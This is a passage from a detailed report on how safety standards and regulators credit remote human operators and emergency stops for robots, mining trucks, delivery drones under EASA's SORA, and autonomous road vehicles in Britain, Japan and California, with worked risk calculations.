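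Newer standards allow the marking under certain conditions. According to the Sick staff in Control Design, the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 requires the wireless system to monitor its ability to control the machine and show the operator its status. The system must also warn the operator before a weakening signal is lost, and stop the machine if the loss lasts longer than a time set by the risk assessment.

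IEC 62745, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), sets out the requirements for wireless control in more detail.

| Problem | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The signal disappears because of range, interference or a flat battery | The machine stops automatically after a set time without a valid signal, which should not exceed 0.5 seconds | Stopping may be dangerous at that moment |
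| A command reaches the wrong machine | An address code or similar measure pairs the controller with its machine | The operator may have selected the wrong machine |
| The signal returns | The machine makes no hazardous movement until someone deliberately restarts it | A person may have entered the danger zone in the meantime |
| One of several active controllers is switched off | If that controller has an emergency stop, the machine stops automatically | The other operators may not know why |
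| Someone resets the stop | The reset takes a deliberate action at the controller that sent it | The operator may not be able to see the danger zone |

The automatic stop relies on a timeout, like a remotely driven car's response to link loss. A controller can also send an explicit stop command, which is faster because the machine doesn't have to wait for the timeout.

The standard also strictly limits the acceptance of corrupted messages, since one could turn a stop into a command to move. One way to comply is to keep the chance of accepting a corrupted message below one in 100 million, assuming that one bit in 1,000 arrives wrong. At ten messages a second, a system that only just met this limit could accept a corrupted message about every 116 days. For safety functions, the rate of accepting corrupted messages must also stay below 1% of the function's permitted rate of dangerous failures.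 If the permitted rate is one failure per million hours, the chance per message must be below about one in 3.6 trillion at the same message rate.

IEC 62745 distinguishes an emergency stop, which must work at all times, from a general safe stop, which must work only while the wireless system is controlling the machine. The emergency stop button is red on a yellow background. The general safe stop button is preferably black and, if red, must not have a yellow background, so that a bystander can tell which button should always work.

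Some manufacturers instead light the emergency stop button only when it is active. *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from the German occupational safety institute IFA, considers two faults. Someone may press a lit button that doesn't work and get no response in an emergency, or may not try a working button because it is unlit. For a handheld controller, IFA wants the monitoring for the first fault to be as reliable as the stop itself, but accepts one grade lower for the second.

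IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft second edition of IEC 62745, adds cybersecurity requirements and covers attacks in which someone jams the signal or records and replays a command. Citing IEC 60204-1, it also notes that a wireless emergency stop should not be the only one on a machine.

### What a performance level measures

ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of a control system from performance level a, the lowest, to e. The grade depends mainly on the rate of dangerous failures, which are those that prevent the safety function from working. Level c allows between one and three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and level e allows fewer than one per ten million hours. IEC standards use a parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL).

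An emergency stop must reach at least performance level c, according to Control Design. For wireless stops, IEC 62745 requires at least level c or SIL 1, and a single fault must not disable the stop. DOLD's *Wireless Emergency Stop* advertises a radio system approved for uses up to the higher level e.

None of these grades depends on the operator. ISO 13850 divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output, and the input begins at the button, so a level e button keeps that grade even if the operator is asleep.

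In the intervention chain, the performance level supports the claim that a command reaches the machine and the machine executes it. It provides no evidence that the operator detects the need, answers in time or decides correctly. Even for the link, it measures only dangerous failures, so a radio link that breaks ten times a day does not lower the performance level if the machine stops safely each time.

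### The humanoid that falls over

Stopping safely is easy for an arm that has brakes and is bolted to the floor, but much harder for a robot that has to balance.

IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

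A category 0 stop makes a standing humanoid collapse. If a robot 1.7 meters tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second (16 mph). A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land closer to its feet, but it could still fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A stop that caused this would break the ISO 13850 rule against creating new hazards.

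| What the stop does | Result for a humanoid | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the power at once | It collapses or topples | It can fall on someone nearby |
| Locks every joint | It holds its posture | In mid-step, it falls like a statue |
| Stops walking but keeps balancing | It stays upright | The power stays on, so this is category 2 and not an emergency stop |
| Kneels or sits down, then cuts the power | It ends in a stable position | It needs time, space and a working balance controller |

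The last option is the most promising, and existing technology supports part of it. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, says that an emergency stop halts dangerous movement but need not switch off the energy supply. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, describes standard functions for motor drives, including "safe stop 1", which brings a motor to a controlled stop before removing its torque, and "safely limited speed". With such functions, a humanoid could slow its arms while its legs lower it to the ground.

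But a controlled stop relies on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. Failure of the balance controller immediately increases the risk, so balancing is itself a safety function under the ISO 12100 definition. Most machines respond to a detected fault by switching off, but a standing humanoid cannot do that safely, so it needs a function that keeps working after a fault. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety*, a white paper from a German industry association, calls this "degraded operation". For a humanoid, it could mean a second, simpler controller that only makes the robot kneel.

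The automatic stop on a lost signal makes the problem worse, because it happens far more often than emergencies. Suppose the radio drops out once a week and the robot falls each time. If someone is within reach 5% of the time, the robot will fall near a person two or three times a year. Suppose also that one emergency a year would injure someone, and that the operator presses the button in time in half of them. The stop then prevents one injury every two years. If one in five falls near a person caused an injury, the stop would cause about as many injuries as it prevented.

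IEC 62745 does not require this outcome. The receiver must switch off its stop outputs, but these outputs initiate the machine's own stop function, so the manufacturer can connect them to a kneeling sequence instead of the power supply.

### What the robot standards cover

No published ISO standard tells manufacturers of balancing industrial robots how to do this. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reports that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable by itself. ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics*, third edition, 2025) covers industrial robots, and ISO 10218-2 covers their installation. These standards distinguish an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger. But according to a proposal on BSI's website, they do not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial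 trucks excludes balancing machines.

ISO 13482 covers service robots, such as those that assist people at home. It treats instability as a hazard, but it does not apply in factories.

The planned standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. According to DIN, work on a European version began in January 2026.

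The draft's scope in ISO's *Robotics* includes robots with legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that a remote worker steers around someone's kitchen would be excluded both because it is in a home and because the worker controls its movement. If it walked by itself in a factory and a remote worker could only stop it, the draft would cover it.

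### A radio on site and a desk in another city

A warehouse robot that moves at 1.5 meters per second might have two remote stop buttons, one on a radio controller held by an operator nearby and one used by an operator watching video in a city 500 miles away. Both buttons could protect their signals in the same way, with regular messages, address codes, error checks and a time limit. The network in between doesn't need a performance level if the equipment at each end detects every missing or corrupted message. Engineers call such a network a black channel. In principle, the distant button could therefore be as well protected against dangerous failures as the radio.

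The distant button will probably interrupt the robot more often, because its messages cross the public internet and perhaps a mobile network, where gaps are common. With a limit of 0.5 seconds, the robot travels at most 0.75 meters after the last valid message before it starts to brake, but it also stops whenever a gap exceeds the limit. A company that lost too much time to these stops might raise the limit to 5 seconds. The robot could then travel 7.5 meters while the button was not working, and the limit would be ten times what IEC 62745 recommends.

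When stopping is safe, a robot that stops automatically soon after losing its link almost never moves without a working stop button, so link failures barely reduce the credit the company can claim for its operators. This does not work for a car on a freeway or a humanoid on a staircase, which may be in more danger after the automatic stop than before it.

The remote button also has difficulty meeting the rule that an emergency stop must work at all times. If the operator connects only when the robot asks for help, no button is available before then, so it would count at most as a general safe stop. An icon on the operator's screen would not qualify as an emergency stop either. Sick staff point out in Control Design that the device must physically open an electrical contact, which a touchscreen can't do.

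Restarting is also harder from a distance. IEC 62745 suggests adding reset buttons at places where someone can see that the danger zone is clear. The operator in the warehouse can walk around the robot to check, but the distant operator has to rely on cameras, which may not show a person lying underneath.

The standard sets no maximum distance, but its examples of fixed control stations are on or near the machine. A company would therefore have to justify extending it to a desk in another city. People in the warehouse would still need their own emergency stop buttons.

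### Autonomous trucks in mines

Remote stops suit mines better than public roads because the site operator controls who enters and what else is moving. ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous mining and earth-moving machines and, according to BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, includes guidance on stop systems, warning devices and safety signs. It covers remote control only where that is part of the autonomous system, and ISO leaves other remote control to ISO 15817. A bulldozer that someone drives from a nearby hill would come under ISO 15817, while an autonomous truck that a control room can take over would come under ISO 17757.

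Stopping is usually a reasonable response for a haul truck, because the truck doesn't fall over and the vehicles behind it can receive the same command. On a ramp, its brakes have to hold without power.

A remote stop may still come too late here. Suppose a truck is traveling at 40 km/h (25 mph) and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. If a surveyor on foot takes 2 seconds to recognize the danger and press a radio stop button, the truck needs about 53 meters to stop, including 22 meters before it receives the command. At a blind corner, the surveyor might not have that much room. The mine therefore has to rely on keeping people and trucks apart and on the truck's own sensors, with the button as a backup.

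### Crediting the channel and the person

A safety case that credits a remote stop should give one figure for the channel, from the button to the motors, and another for the chance that someone presses the button in time. Suppose the channel only just reaches level c, with three dangerous failures per million hours, and staff test it once a month. If a failure stays hidden until the next test, the channel will be out of order for half a month on average after each failure. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then

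$$0.000003 \times \frac{730}{2} \approx 0.001$$

where 730 is the number of hours in a month. At level e, it is less than 0.00004. The table combines these values with two assumptions about the operator.

| Emergencies in which the operator presses too late or not at all | Total failures, level c channel | Total failures, level e channel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

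A better channel hardly changes the total. Replacing a level c system with a level e one would improve the equipment at least thirtyfold but leave the people around the robots almost exactly as safe as before. Even the 10% in the first row is generous, because process plants normally allow that figure for a trained operator with several minutes to respond.

The two figures also need different evidence. Pressing the button at the start of every shift would find hidden faults sooner and support the figure for the channel, but not the figure for the operator, who knows the test is coming and doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong.

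## How do European and US drone rules credit a remote pilot?

European drone rules give set amounts of credit for some of a remote crew's work. A crew that watches the ground and steers the drone away from people can claim roughly a tenfold cut in risk, and helpers who watch the sky can lower the flight's collision class. US rules give no such credit. They require most commercial drones to stay within sight of the pilot or a helper, and the rule intended to change this was still not final in early December 2026.

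### What SORA measures

The European method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out in its *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the current edition, 2.5 (EASA, *ED Decision 2025/018/R*, 2025). SORA applies to the "specific" category, between low-risk "open" flights and those that need certification. In these rules, "operator" means the company, and the remote pilot is the person in command of the flight.

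SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in airspace where pilots keep clear of each other by themselves, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers separate the aircraft.

Under SORA, every flight is either in control, meaning the crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger, or out of control, meaning the outcome "highly relies on providence" or no contingency procedure can deal with the problem. The scoring determines how rare a company's losses of control must be, which SORA expresses as a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI.

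### A delivery flight, step by step

Suppose a company flies parcels by drone from a warehouse to a suburb, out of the pilot's sight. The drone is 2.5 meters across, weighs 12 kg, has a top speed of 30 meters per second and flies at 100 meters. The most crowded part of the route has 1,500 people per square kilometer.

1. The company describes the flight, including the space the drone will use and a buffer on the ground around it.
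2. It looks up the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the number of people below. Here the class is 6 on a scale of 1 to 10.
3. It subtracts points for measures that protect people on the ground. Most residents are indoors, and a drone under 25 kg is unlikely to break through a roof, so the class falls to 5. If the crew also watches the ground and steers around people, it falls to 4.
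4. It finds the air risk class, from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d (many). Suppose this route is class c.
5. It may lower that class. If observers along the route can see the drone, scan the sky and talk to the pilot in real time, the class falls to b. Observers cannot bring it down to a.
6. It shows how the drone will avoid an aircraft that does appear.
7. It reads the SAIL from a table that combines the ground and air classes.
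8. It shows that the drone will not fly off into the surrounding area. In this case that area extends 5.4 kilometers, the distance the drone covers in three minutes at top speed.
9. It meets 17 operational safety objectives, such as crew training and a suitable radio link. The higher the SAIL, the stricter they are.
10. It collects the evidence in a portfolio, which EASA describes as a structured argument that provides a safety case.

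The table shows how the crew's work affects the result.

| What people do during the flight | Ground class | Air class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task below | 5 | c | IV |
| The crew watches the ground and steers around people | 4 | c | IV |
| Observers watch the sky | 5 | b | IV |
| Both | 4 | b | III |

Neither task lowers the SAIL by itself, because the larger of the two risks sets the level. A company that posted observers to watch only the sky would still have to meet the requirements of SAIL IV.

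### What the crew's credit permits

SORA's figures make it possible to check what the crew's credit does to the risk on the ground. For a drone of this size, EASA assumes that a crash endangers an area of 65 square meters and that most impacts are fatal. With 1,500 people per square kilometer, that area contains 0.1 people on average. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is then roughly

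$$r \times 0.1 \times h \times g$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the company loses control, $h$ is the share of people who are outdoors, and $g$ is the share whom the crew fails to steer around. EASA puts $h$ at no more than about 10%.

At SAIL IV, the company must lose control less than once in 10,000 hours. Without a crew watching the ground, $g$ is 1, and the result is 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one death per million hours, which is the target. At SAIL III, EASA's figures imply a limit of about once in 1,000 hours. If the crew steers around 90% of the people, $g$ is 0.1, and the result is again one death per million hours. The credit therefore allows the company to lose control ten times as often.

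If the crew steers around only half of the people, the drone would cause five deaths per million hours, five times the target. This could easily happen in a suburb, where a pilot who turns away from one street arrives over the next.

Still, this credit has an advantage over credit for an emergency stop. The pilot can choose emptier ground at any point in the flight before anything fails, so nobody has to react within a second or two.

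### Robustness

SORA links the size of a credit to the evidence for it through a rating called robustness. This is the lower of two ratings: integrity, which is how much a measure reduces the risk, and assurance, which is how certain that reduction is. For low assurance, the company usually declares that the measure works, and for medium assurance it has supporting evidence. For high assurance, the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim.

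If a parachute cuts the risk of a fatal impact by 99%, but the only proof is the manufacturer's own tests, its integrity is high and its assurance is medium. Its robustness is therefore medium, and it earns one point instead of two. Each point stands for about a tenfold reduction in risk.

| Measure | Points at low robustness | Points at medium | Points at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings shelter people | 1 | 2 | Not available |
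| The company limits when and where it flies | Not available | 1 | 2 |
| The crew watches the ground | 1 | Not available | Not available |
| The drone hits the ground less hard, for example with a parachute | Not available | 1 | 2 |

A company can earn only one point for ground observation, and does so by documenting its procedures and declaring that they work. If the crew relies on cameras, the authority decides what proof it will accept. One point is about the credit that process plants normally allow for a trained operator's response to an alarm, but the plants must show that several strict conditions hold.

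EASA says companies should use the tenfold figure to check the reduction they claim. The delivery company could do this by comparing the number of people under its planned routes with the number under the paths its pilots actually flew. If the second number is more than about a tenth of the first, the company does not qualify for the point.

Companies can also gather evidence by flying. If a company loses control $r$ times per hour on average, the chance of flying $n$ hours without a loss is $e^{-rn}$. This falls to 5% when $rn$ is about 3, so after $n$ hours without a loss the company can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. EASA therefore sets minimums of 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. In its example, a company allowed to fly over areas with 500 people per square kilometer could move up to areas with 5,000 after 3,000 hours without losing control.

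These hours already reflect whatever the crew contributed, as a robotaxi fleet's collision record does. If a company used them to set its loss rate and then lowered that rate further for its pilots' skill in emergencies, it would count that skill twice.

### Avoiding other aircraft

A remote pilot has limited time to avoid another aircraft. SORA divides the task into five functions: detect, decide, command, execute and feedback. The first four resemble the intervention chain for a ground robot, which leaves out feedback. Feedback gives the pilot new information about the other aircraft, so the pilot can correct a maneuver that isn't working.

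If no observers are posted, the requirements for detecting and avoiding other aircraft depend on the air risk class. Class a has no requirements. In class b, the pilot can use equipment built to lower standards than aviation equipment, and usually avoids other aircraft below 500 feet by descending rapidly. Class c requires aviation-quality systems. In class d, where crewed aircraft are frequent, companies that fly routinely should expect to meet recognized standards for detect-and-avoid systems.

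Observers make all of this unnecessary. EASA accepts them as a way to avoid collisions in every air class, so an operator gets credit for them twice, once for lowering the class and again for replacing the detect-and-avoid system. EASA assumes that an observer can't detect an aircraft more than about 3.7 kilometers (2 nautical miles) away. The communication delay between observer and pilot should be under 15 seconds.

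That limit is generous. Suppose a helicopter approaches at 100 knots, the drone is flying toward it at 30 meters per second, and an observer next to the drone's path spots it at 3.7 kilometers. They will meet in about 46 seconds. If the message takes the full 15 seconds and the drone needs 25 seconds to descend, about 6 seconds remain for the observer to recognize the danger, the pilot to decide and the command to arrive. If the drone were hovering, about 32 seconds would remain. EASA warns that the detection range varies with weather, aircraft size and closing speed, and that the company may have to adjust its procedures.

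SORA's safety objective for the radio link between pilot and drone lists four properties: the longest time an exchange may take, availability, continuity and integrity. It sets no values for them, so the company has to determine what its flight requires and show that the link provides it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the link throughout the flight. At SAIL III, a warning when the signal becomes too weak may be enough.

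### When the drone is already falling

A drone that loses all its motors at 100 meters reaches the ground in about 4.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. If the signal's round trip takes half a second and the pilot needs 3 seconds to respond, its parachute opens after the drone has fallen 60 meters, about one second before it would hit the ground.

SORA allows a pilot to trigger the parachute at medium robustness, which earns one point. For two points, the parachute must open automatically, though a manual trigger may be added. EASA notes that automatic activation may be necessary when the reaction time is critical or when the pilot cannot tell that it is needed.

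SORA also has a rule that no single failure should both cause the loss of control and make the parachute less effective. If a drone crashes because its radio link fails, a parachute that depends on a command over the same link breaks this rule.

The company also needs a way to end the flight if the drone leaves its planned space. At the low and medium levels of containment, either no probable single failure may take the drone outside this space, or the chance of it leaving must be below one per 1,000 flight hours. At the high level, the limit is one per 10,000. The crew can start the emergency procedure, but if the link has failed, a system on the drone has to start it.

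After a crash, the crew follows an emergency response plan, which covers secondary harm such as a fire. The plan earns no points, but it is a condition for the flight, as part of the objective on procedures. It has to be practical enough to carry out under stress.

### Competence as a condition

Crew training doesn't lower the SAIL either, but an operation with a higher SAIL requires better evidence about the pilot. The table shows some of the 17 objectives that concern people.

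| Subject | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew training | The company declares it | The company has a syllabus and evidence of practical training | Same as III | The authority approves the syllabus and checks the crew's skills |
| Fitness for duty | Crew members declare themselves fit and report if they are not | The company also sets and logs duty and rest times | Same as III | Medical standards and fatigue management also apply |
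| Screens and controls | Inspection or analysis | Inspection or analysis | Demonstration or simulation | Demonstration or simulation |
| Emergency procedures | Flight tests or simulation | The authority also validates the procedures and tests | Same as III | Same as III |
| Protection against the pilot's wrong inputs | Not required | Covers one wrong input in normal conditions | Covers several errors, including in emergencies | Same as IV, with stricter proof |

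This separation is sensible, because training does not itself reduce risk. But the objectives leave a gap for anyone who wants to credit a pilot's reactions. The evaluation of screens and controls has to cover the crew's workload in an emergency and the expected delays in emergency procedures only at SAIL VI, so the delivery company could meet that objective at SAIL III without timing any pilots.

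### One pilot, several drones

SORA covers simultaneous flights of several drones, but its tables for the ground class and the SAIL do not include the number of drones per pilot. For drones that fly in relation to each other, as in a light show, EASA recommends examining failures that could affect all of them and consulting the authority. SORA does not yet cover collisions between two drones, though EASA expects companies to keep their own drones apart. EASA also accepts that a flight with enough automation might leave the pilot unable to intervene.

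The company therefore has to check whether its credit still holds when it gives a pilot more drones. Suppose one pilot watches the ground for eight delivery drones, looking at each drone's video an eighth of the time, and avoids 90% of the people while looking. The pilot then avoids only about 11% of the people along each route, so $g$ in the formula rises from 0.1 to 0.89 and the expected rate of deaths is about nine times the target.

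A network failure that hit all eight drones at once would be worse, because the pilot would have eight emergencies in the same minute.

### Waivers and Part 108 in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced Part 107, its main rule for commercial drones, in 2016. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds and makes the remote pilot in command responsible for compliance. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the pilot or a network of observers has to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, and that a company generally needs an individual waiver to fly farther. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes these waivers as few, complex to obtain and restrictive.

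On August 7, 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed Part 108, which would make longer flights routine. The law firm Knobbe Martens lists package delivery, agriculture and aerial surveying among the rule's intended uses. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from sites with controlled access and FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the organization, which National Law Review says would be accountable for safety management, maintenance, flight oversight and technological safeguards.

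Part 108 is not yet in force. In January 2026, the aviation news service AIN (2026) thought the FAA could finish the rule by the end of March. The FAA sent the final version to the White House for review on July 10, and its content was not public at that point (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on December 3, four days before the deadline set by law (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A company therefore can't yet cite the rule as support for crediting supervisors, flight coordinators or onboard automation, whatever it will require of them.

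The proposal's emphasis on organizations and technology suggests a different approach from SORA's. SORA gives points for some of what people do during a flight, although a parachute earns two points only if it opens automatically. A US company that expects a remote human operator to catch what the automation misses would still need a figure for how often the operator succeeds, which a license or job title does not provide.

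The FAA has more flight data than most companies could collect. In the first phase of BEYOND, its test program, participants made over 48,000 flights beyond visual line of sight, and the FAA says the data helped inform the rule (ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*). If these flights lasted 15 minutes on average, they add up to 12,000 hours. Even with no losses of control, that would support a loss-of-control rate of about one in 4,000 hours, short of the one in 10,000 for SAIL IV. EASA would also let companies pool their hours only if their drones, procedures and training were equivalent.

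### What carries over to ground robots

The robustness rule would work for any machine. A robotaxi company that claimed its remote staff prevent 99% of a certain kind of collision, with only its own statement as proof, would get little or no credit. The principle of giving credit for steps taken before anything goes wrong also applies to other machines. A remote worker who keeps delivery robots away from a school gate at 8 a.m. reduces the number of children near a robot that might fail, and has several minutes to do it.

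SORA's numbers do not carry over to sidewalk robots, because they depend on the separation between drones and people. A company can route a drone over fields and calculate how many people it might hit if it fell. A sidewalk robot travels among unsheltered people for its whole trip. Population density is also a poor measure of the danger at a curb, where a single cyclist matters more than thousands of people in nearby buildings. The air risk class has no equivalent on a public street either, because robots there cannot be separated from other traffic by reserved space or altitude.

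The concept of losing control also fits robotaxis badly. A drone that stays on its planned route at its planned height rarely hurts anyone. The Waymo car in Austin was working as designed when it drove past the school bus, so a count of losses of control would probably have missed the event. A robotaxi company could record 3,000 hours without a loss of control even if its cars had run red lights during that time.

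SORA's approach fits closed sites best. It gives the delivery drone a ground class of 1 over an area where the company keeps out everyone not involved in the flight. A mine or a fenced warehouse can likewise keep uninvolved people away from its trucks and robots. The person in the control room can help keep them out, which is easier than stopping a truck in time.

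## What do road-vehicle regulators ask of remote operators?

The road-traffic rules of Britain, Japan, Germany, the European Union and California make remote operators a legal duty or a condition of a permit. Unlike European drone rules, which award points for some of a remote crew's work, they leave the company to argue how much risk its operators remove.

A company can meet a legal duty without lowering risk. If a law requires remote staff to answer calls within 30 seconds, they comply by answering in time, whether or not what they do next helps. Citing this compliance in a safety case would not prove that operators prevent collisions, because it shows only that someone was there to answer.

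### Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, only a company with an operator's license may oversee a journey with no user in charge, meaning one in which nobody in the vehicle is in a position to take over, such as a driverless taxi ride. That company has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Another organization, usually the developer, is the authorized self-driving entity and is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

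The Act therefore requires oversight, but limits what a company can gain from it. Before a vehicle can be used in this way, it must pass a self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

The car that loses a steering computer on a bridge would fail the test if it were safe only because a remote operator was watching and ready to steer it to the far end. This is an inference from the definition, as the Act does not discuss credit. The company could still rely on its staff for slower work, such as moving a stopped car sooner or calling an ambulance.

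The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles. These aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the roads to be safer with them than without them. If the government judges this by a service's collision record, that record will already include the effect of the remote staff.

The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations. In June 2025, the government announced that it would allow pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026 and put the rest of the Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The pilots run under a separate permit for automated passenger services. On that timetable, operator licensing starts after the first pilots, so a pilot service cannot cite license conditions as evidence that its remote staff are competent.

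The government's code of practice for trials calls for a safety driver or operator, in or out of the vehicle, who is ready and able to take control. This means a remote person can be the backup in a trial, though not in an authorized service. A company that wanted to use its trial record to support an authorization would have to count the collisions its remote safety operators prevented as if they had happened.

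### Japan and the Eiheiji carts

Japan has allowed Level 4 services on its roads since April 1, 2023, when amendments to its Road Traffic Act took effect. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must submit an operation plan that covers matters such as the vehicles, route, hours and staff. It must also appoint a specified automated operation supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely.

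The vehicle's own equipment, rather than a remote supervisor acting as a backup driver, has to stop the vehicle safely when its approved conditions no longer hold. The transport ministry approves the vehicle separately. The supervisor has to check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the operation at once if it is not. After a crash, the company has to alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene.

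The permit thus requires both a supervisor and a working link, which keeps a company from running vehicles that nobody can see. The link requirement also means that the vehicle stops whenever the monitoring equipment fails, so its safety case has to show that those stops are safe.

Japan's first service with such a permit began in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture. Electric carts follow a cable buried under a two-kilometer stretch of a former railroad line, at no more than 12 km/h (7 mph). One remote supervisor watches up to three carts. On October 29, 2023, a cart touched a parked bicycle, but nobody was hurt.

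The operators suspended the service. Investigators found that the cart's image recognition had failed to identify the bicycle as an obstacle because its training data had included too few images of bicycles without riders. The operators improved the software and resumed the service in March 2024.

Correcting the software made sense because the supervisor had little chance of preventing the contact. At 12 km/h, a cart covers nearly 12 meters in the 3.5 seconds assumed earlier for the signal's round trip and a human response. The supervisor would have had to be watching the right cart and notice from more than 12 meters away that it was not going to stop. One minor contact does not show how often supervisors prevent collisions, but it gives no support for crediting them with doing so. Crediting them with ending a trip and sending help is easier to defend.

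### California's safety case

California's DMV requires a safety case. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on April 28, under which a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

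The required contents of the safety case are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. For remote operations, the company has to describe:

- what triggers a request for assistance, and the response times
- the data that the remote assistant receives, and how it helps them understand the scene
- the average and maximum latency, and the tests showing that operations are robust at those latencies
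- the training of remote staff

Three of these items match steps in the intervention chain: detecting the need, the link, and answering in time. For the fourth step, a correct decision, the list covers only training. It omits how often assistants decide correctly, how often the car follows a wrong answer, and what the car would do without help. A company could therefore complete every item without stating how much risk its remote staff remove.

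California's latency requirement is an improvement because a company that wants a driverless permit must give the DMV its average and maximum latency, whereas Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency figures.

A company does not have to give the California DMV all its evidence, but it must explain how that evidence supports its safety case. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives the reason, which is that the evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV declined to prescribe one safety standard because it found that no single standard covers automated driving. It may consult outside experts and ask for more information. If it does neither, a reviewer could read that staff drills support a 95% success rate without seeing any evidence from the drills.

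San Francisco's county transportation authority made the more basic objection that the draft rules prohibited unreasonable risk without giving a metric for calculating risk or a threshold for what is unreasonable (SFCTA, 2025). The adopted definition of a safety case still includes no number. Without one, neither the company nor the DMV can tell whether remote staff who succeed 87% of the time are good enough.

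The rules do limit the credit a remote operator can receive. A company that wants to test without a driver has to certify that its system is Level 4 or 5 under J3016, so it cannot rely on a remote person for the fallback. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also defines a fallback-ready user as someone in the driver's seat, which excludes a Level 3 service whose fallback-ready user sits in an office.

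### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

The DMV says it aligned its definitions of remote staff with J3016 after industry comments, but its definition of a remote assistant goes further. Besides helping a trip continue, an assistant may alert the car that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. This alert serves a safety purpose, so a company could claim safety credit for it if its assistants could notice when a fallback was needed.

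The rules for remote drivers are very different from those for remote assistants. The table includes the location rule from SB 1246, a state law that takes effect in July 2028.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual DMV permit | Required | Not required |
| License | Valid, held for at least three years, with any endorsement the vehicle needs | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no injury crash at fault, no drunk- or drugged-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
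| Training | Certified for each type of task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company describes the risk and how it will reduce it | No requirement |
| Staffing | The company describes how it assigns people | The company describes how it decides how many people it needs |
| Location from July 2028 | United States | No requirement |

An earlier draft was stricter about assistants, requiring an individual permit for each of them as well as for every driver. SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, supported this requirement. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the draft would also have made companies assess and describe a maximum number of vehicles, apparently for each remote worker. Under the adopted rules, companies must describe their process for deciding how many assistants to have available. This is arguably better than a fixed ratio, but the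 rules set no minimum result that the process must achieve.

Every remote assistant must be able to immobilize the car and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, where it stays and does not drive itself. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the industry's description of assistants as only offering advice that the car may reject. It also lets assistants cause harm in a new way, by mistakenly stopping a car on a fast road, so a safety case has to count such stops among the wrong commands an assistant might give.

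Since July 1, 2026, companies have also had to connect emergency services with remote staff within 30 seconds, both by phone and through a voice device on the vehicle. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle. The San Francisco blackout showed the need for this rule. But companies certify their own compliance when they apply for a permit. SFMTA had asked the DMV to collect data on how often companies meet the limit, and was disappointed that the rules relied on self-certification alone.

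The DMV will also collect data on system failures, hard braking, collisions, mileage and immobilizations. It counts a car as immobilized only if the car has stopped in an active lane, cannot continue driving and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, whether at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until an assistant's advice gets it moving does not count. Immobilization reports would therefore omit nearly all of the long stops that Waymo logged during the blackout.

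The data would therefore show cases in which remote assistance could not free the car, but not how long cars waited for help or how often they requested it, so nobody could calculate a success rate.

### Waymo's staff abroad

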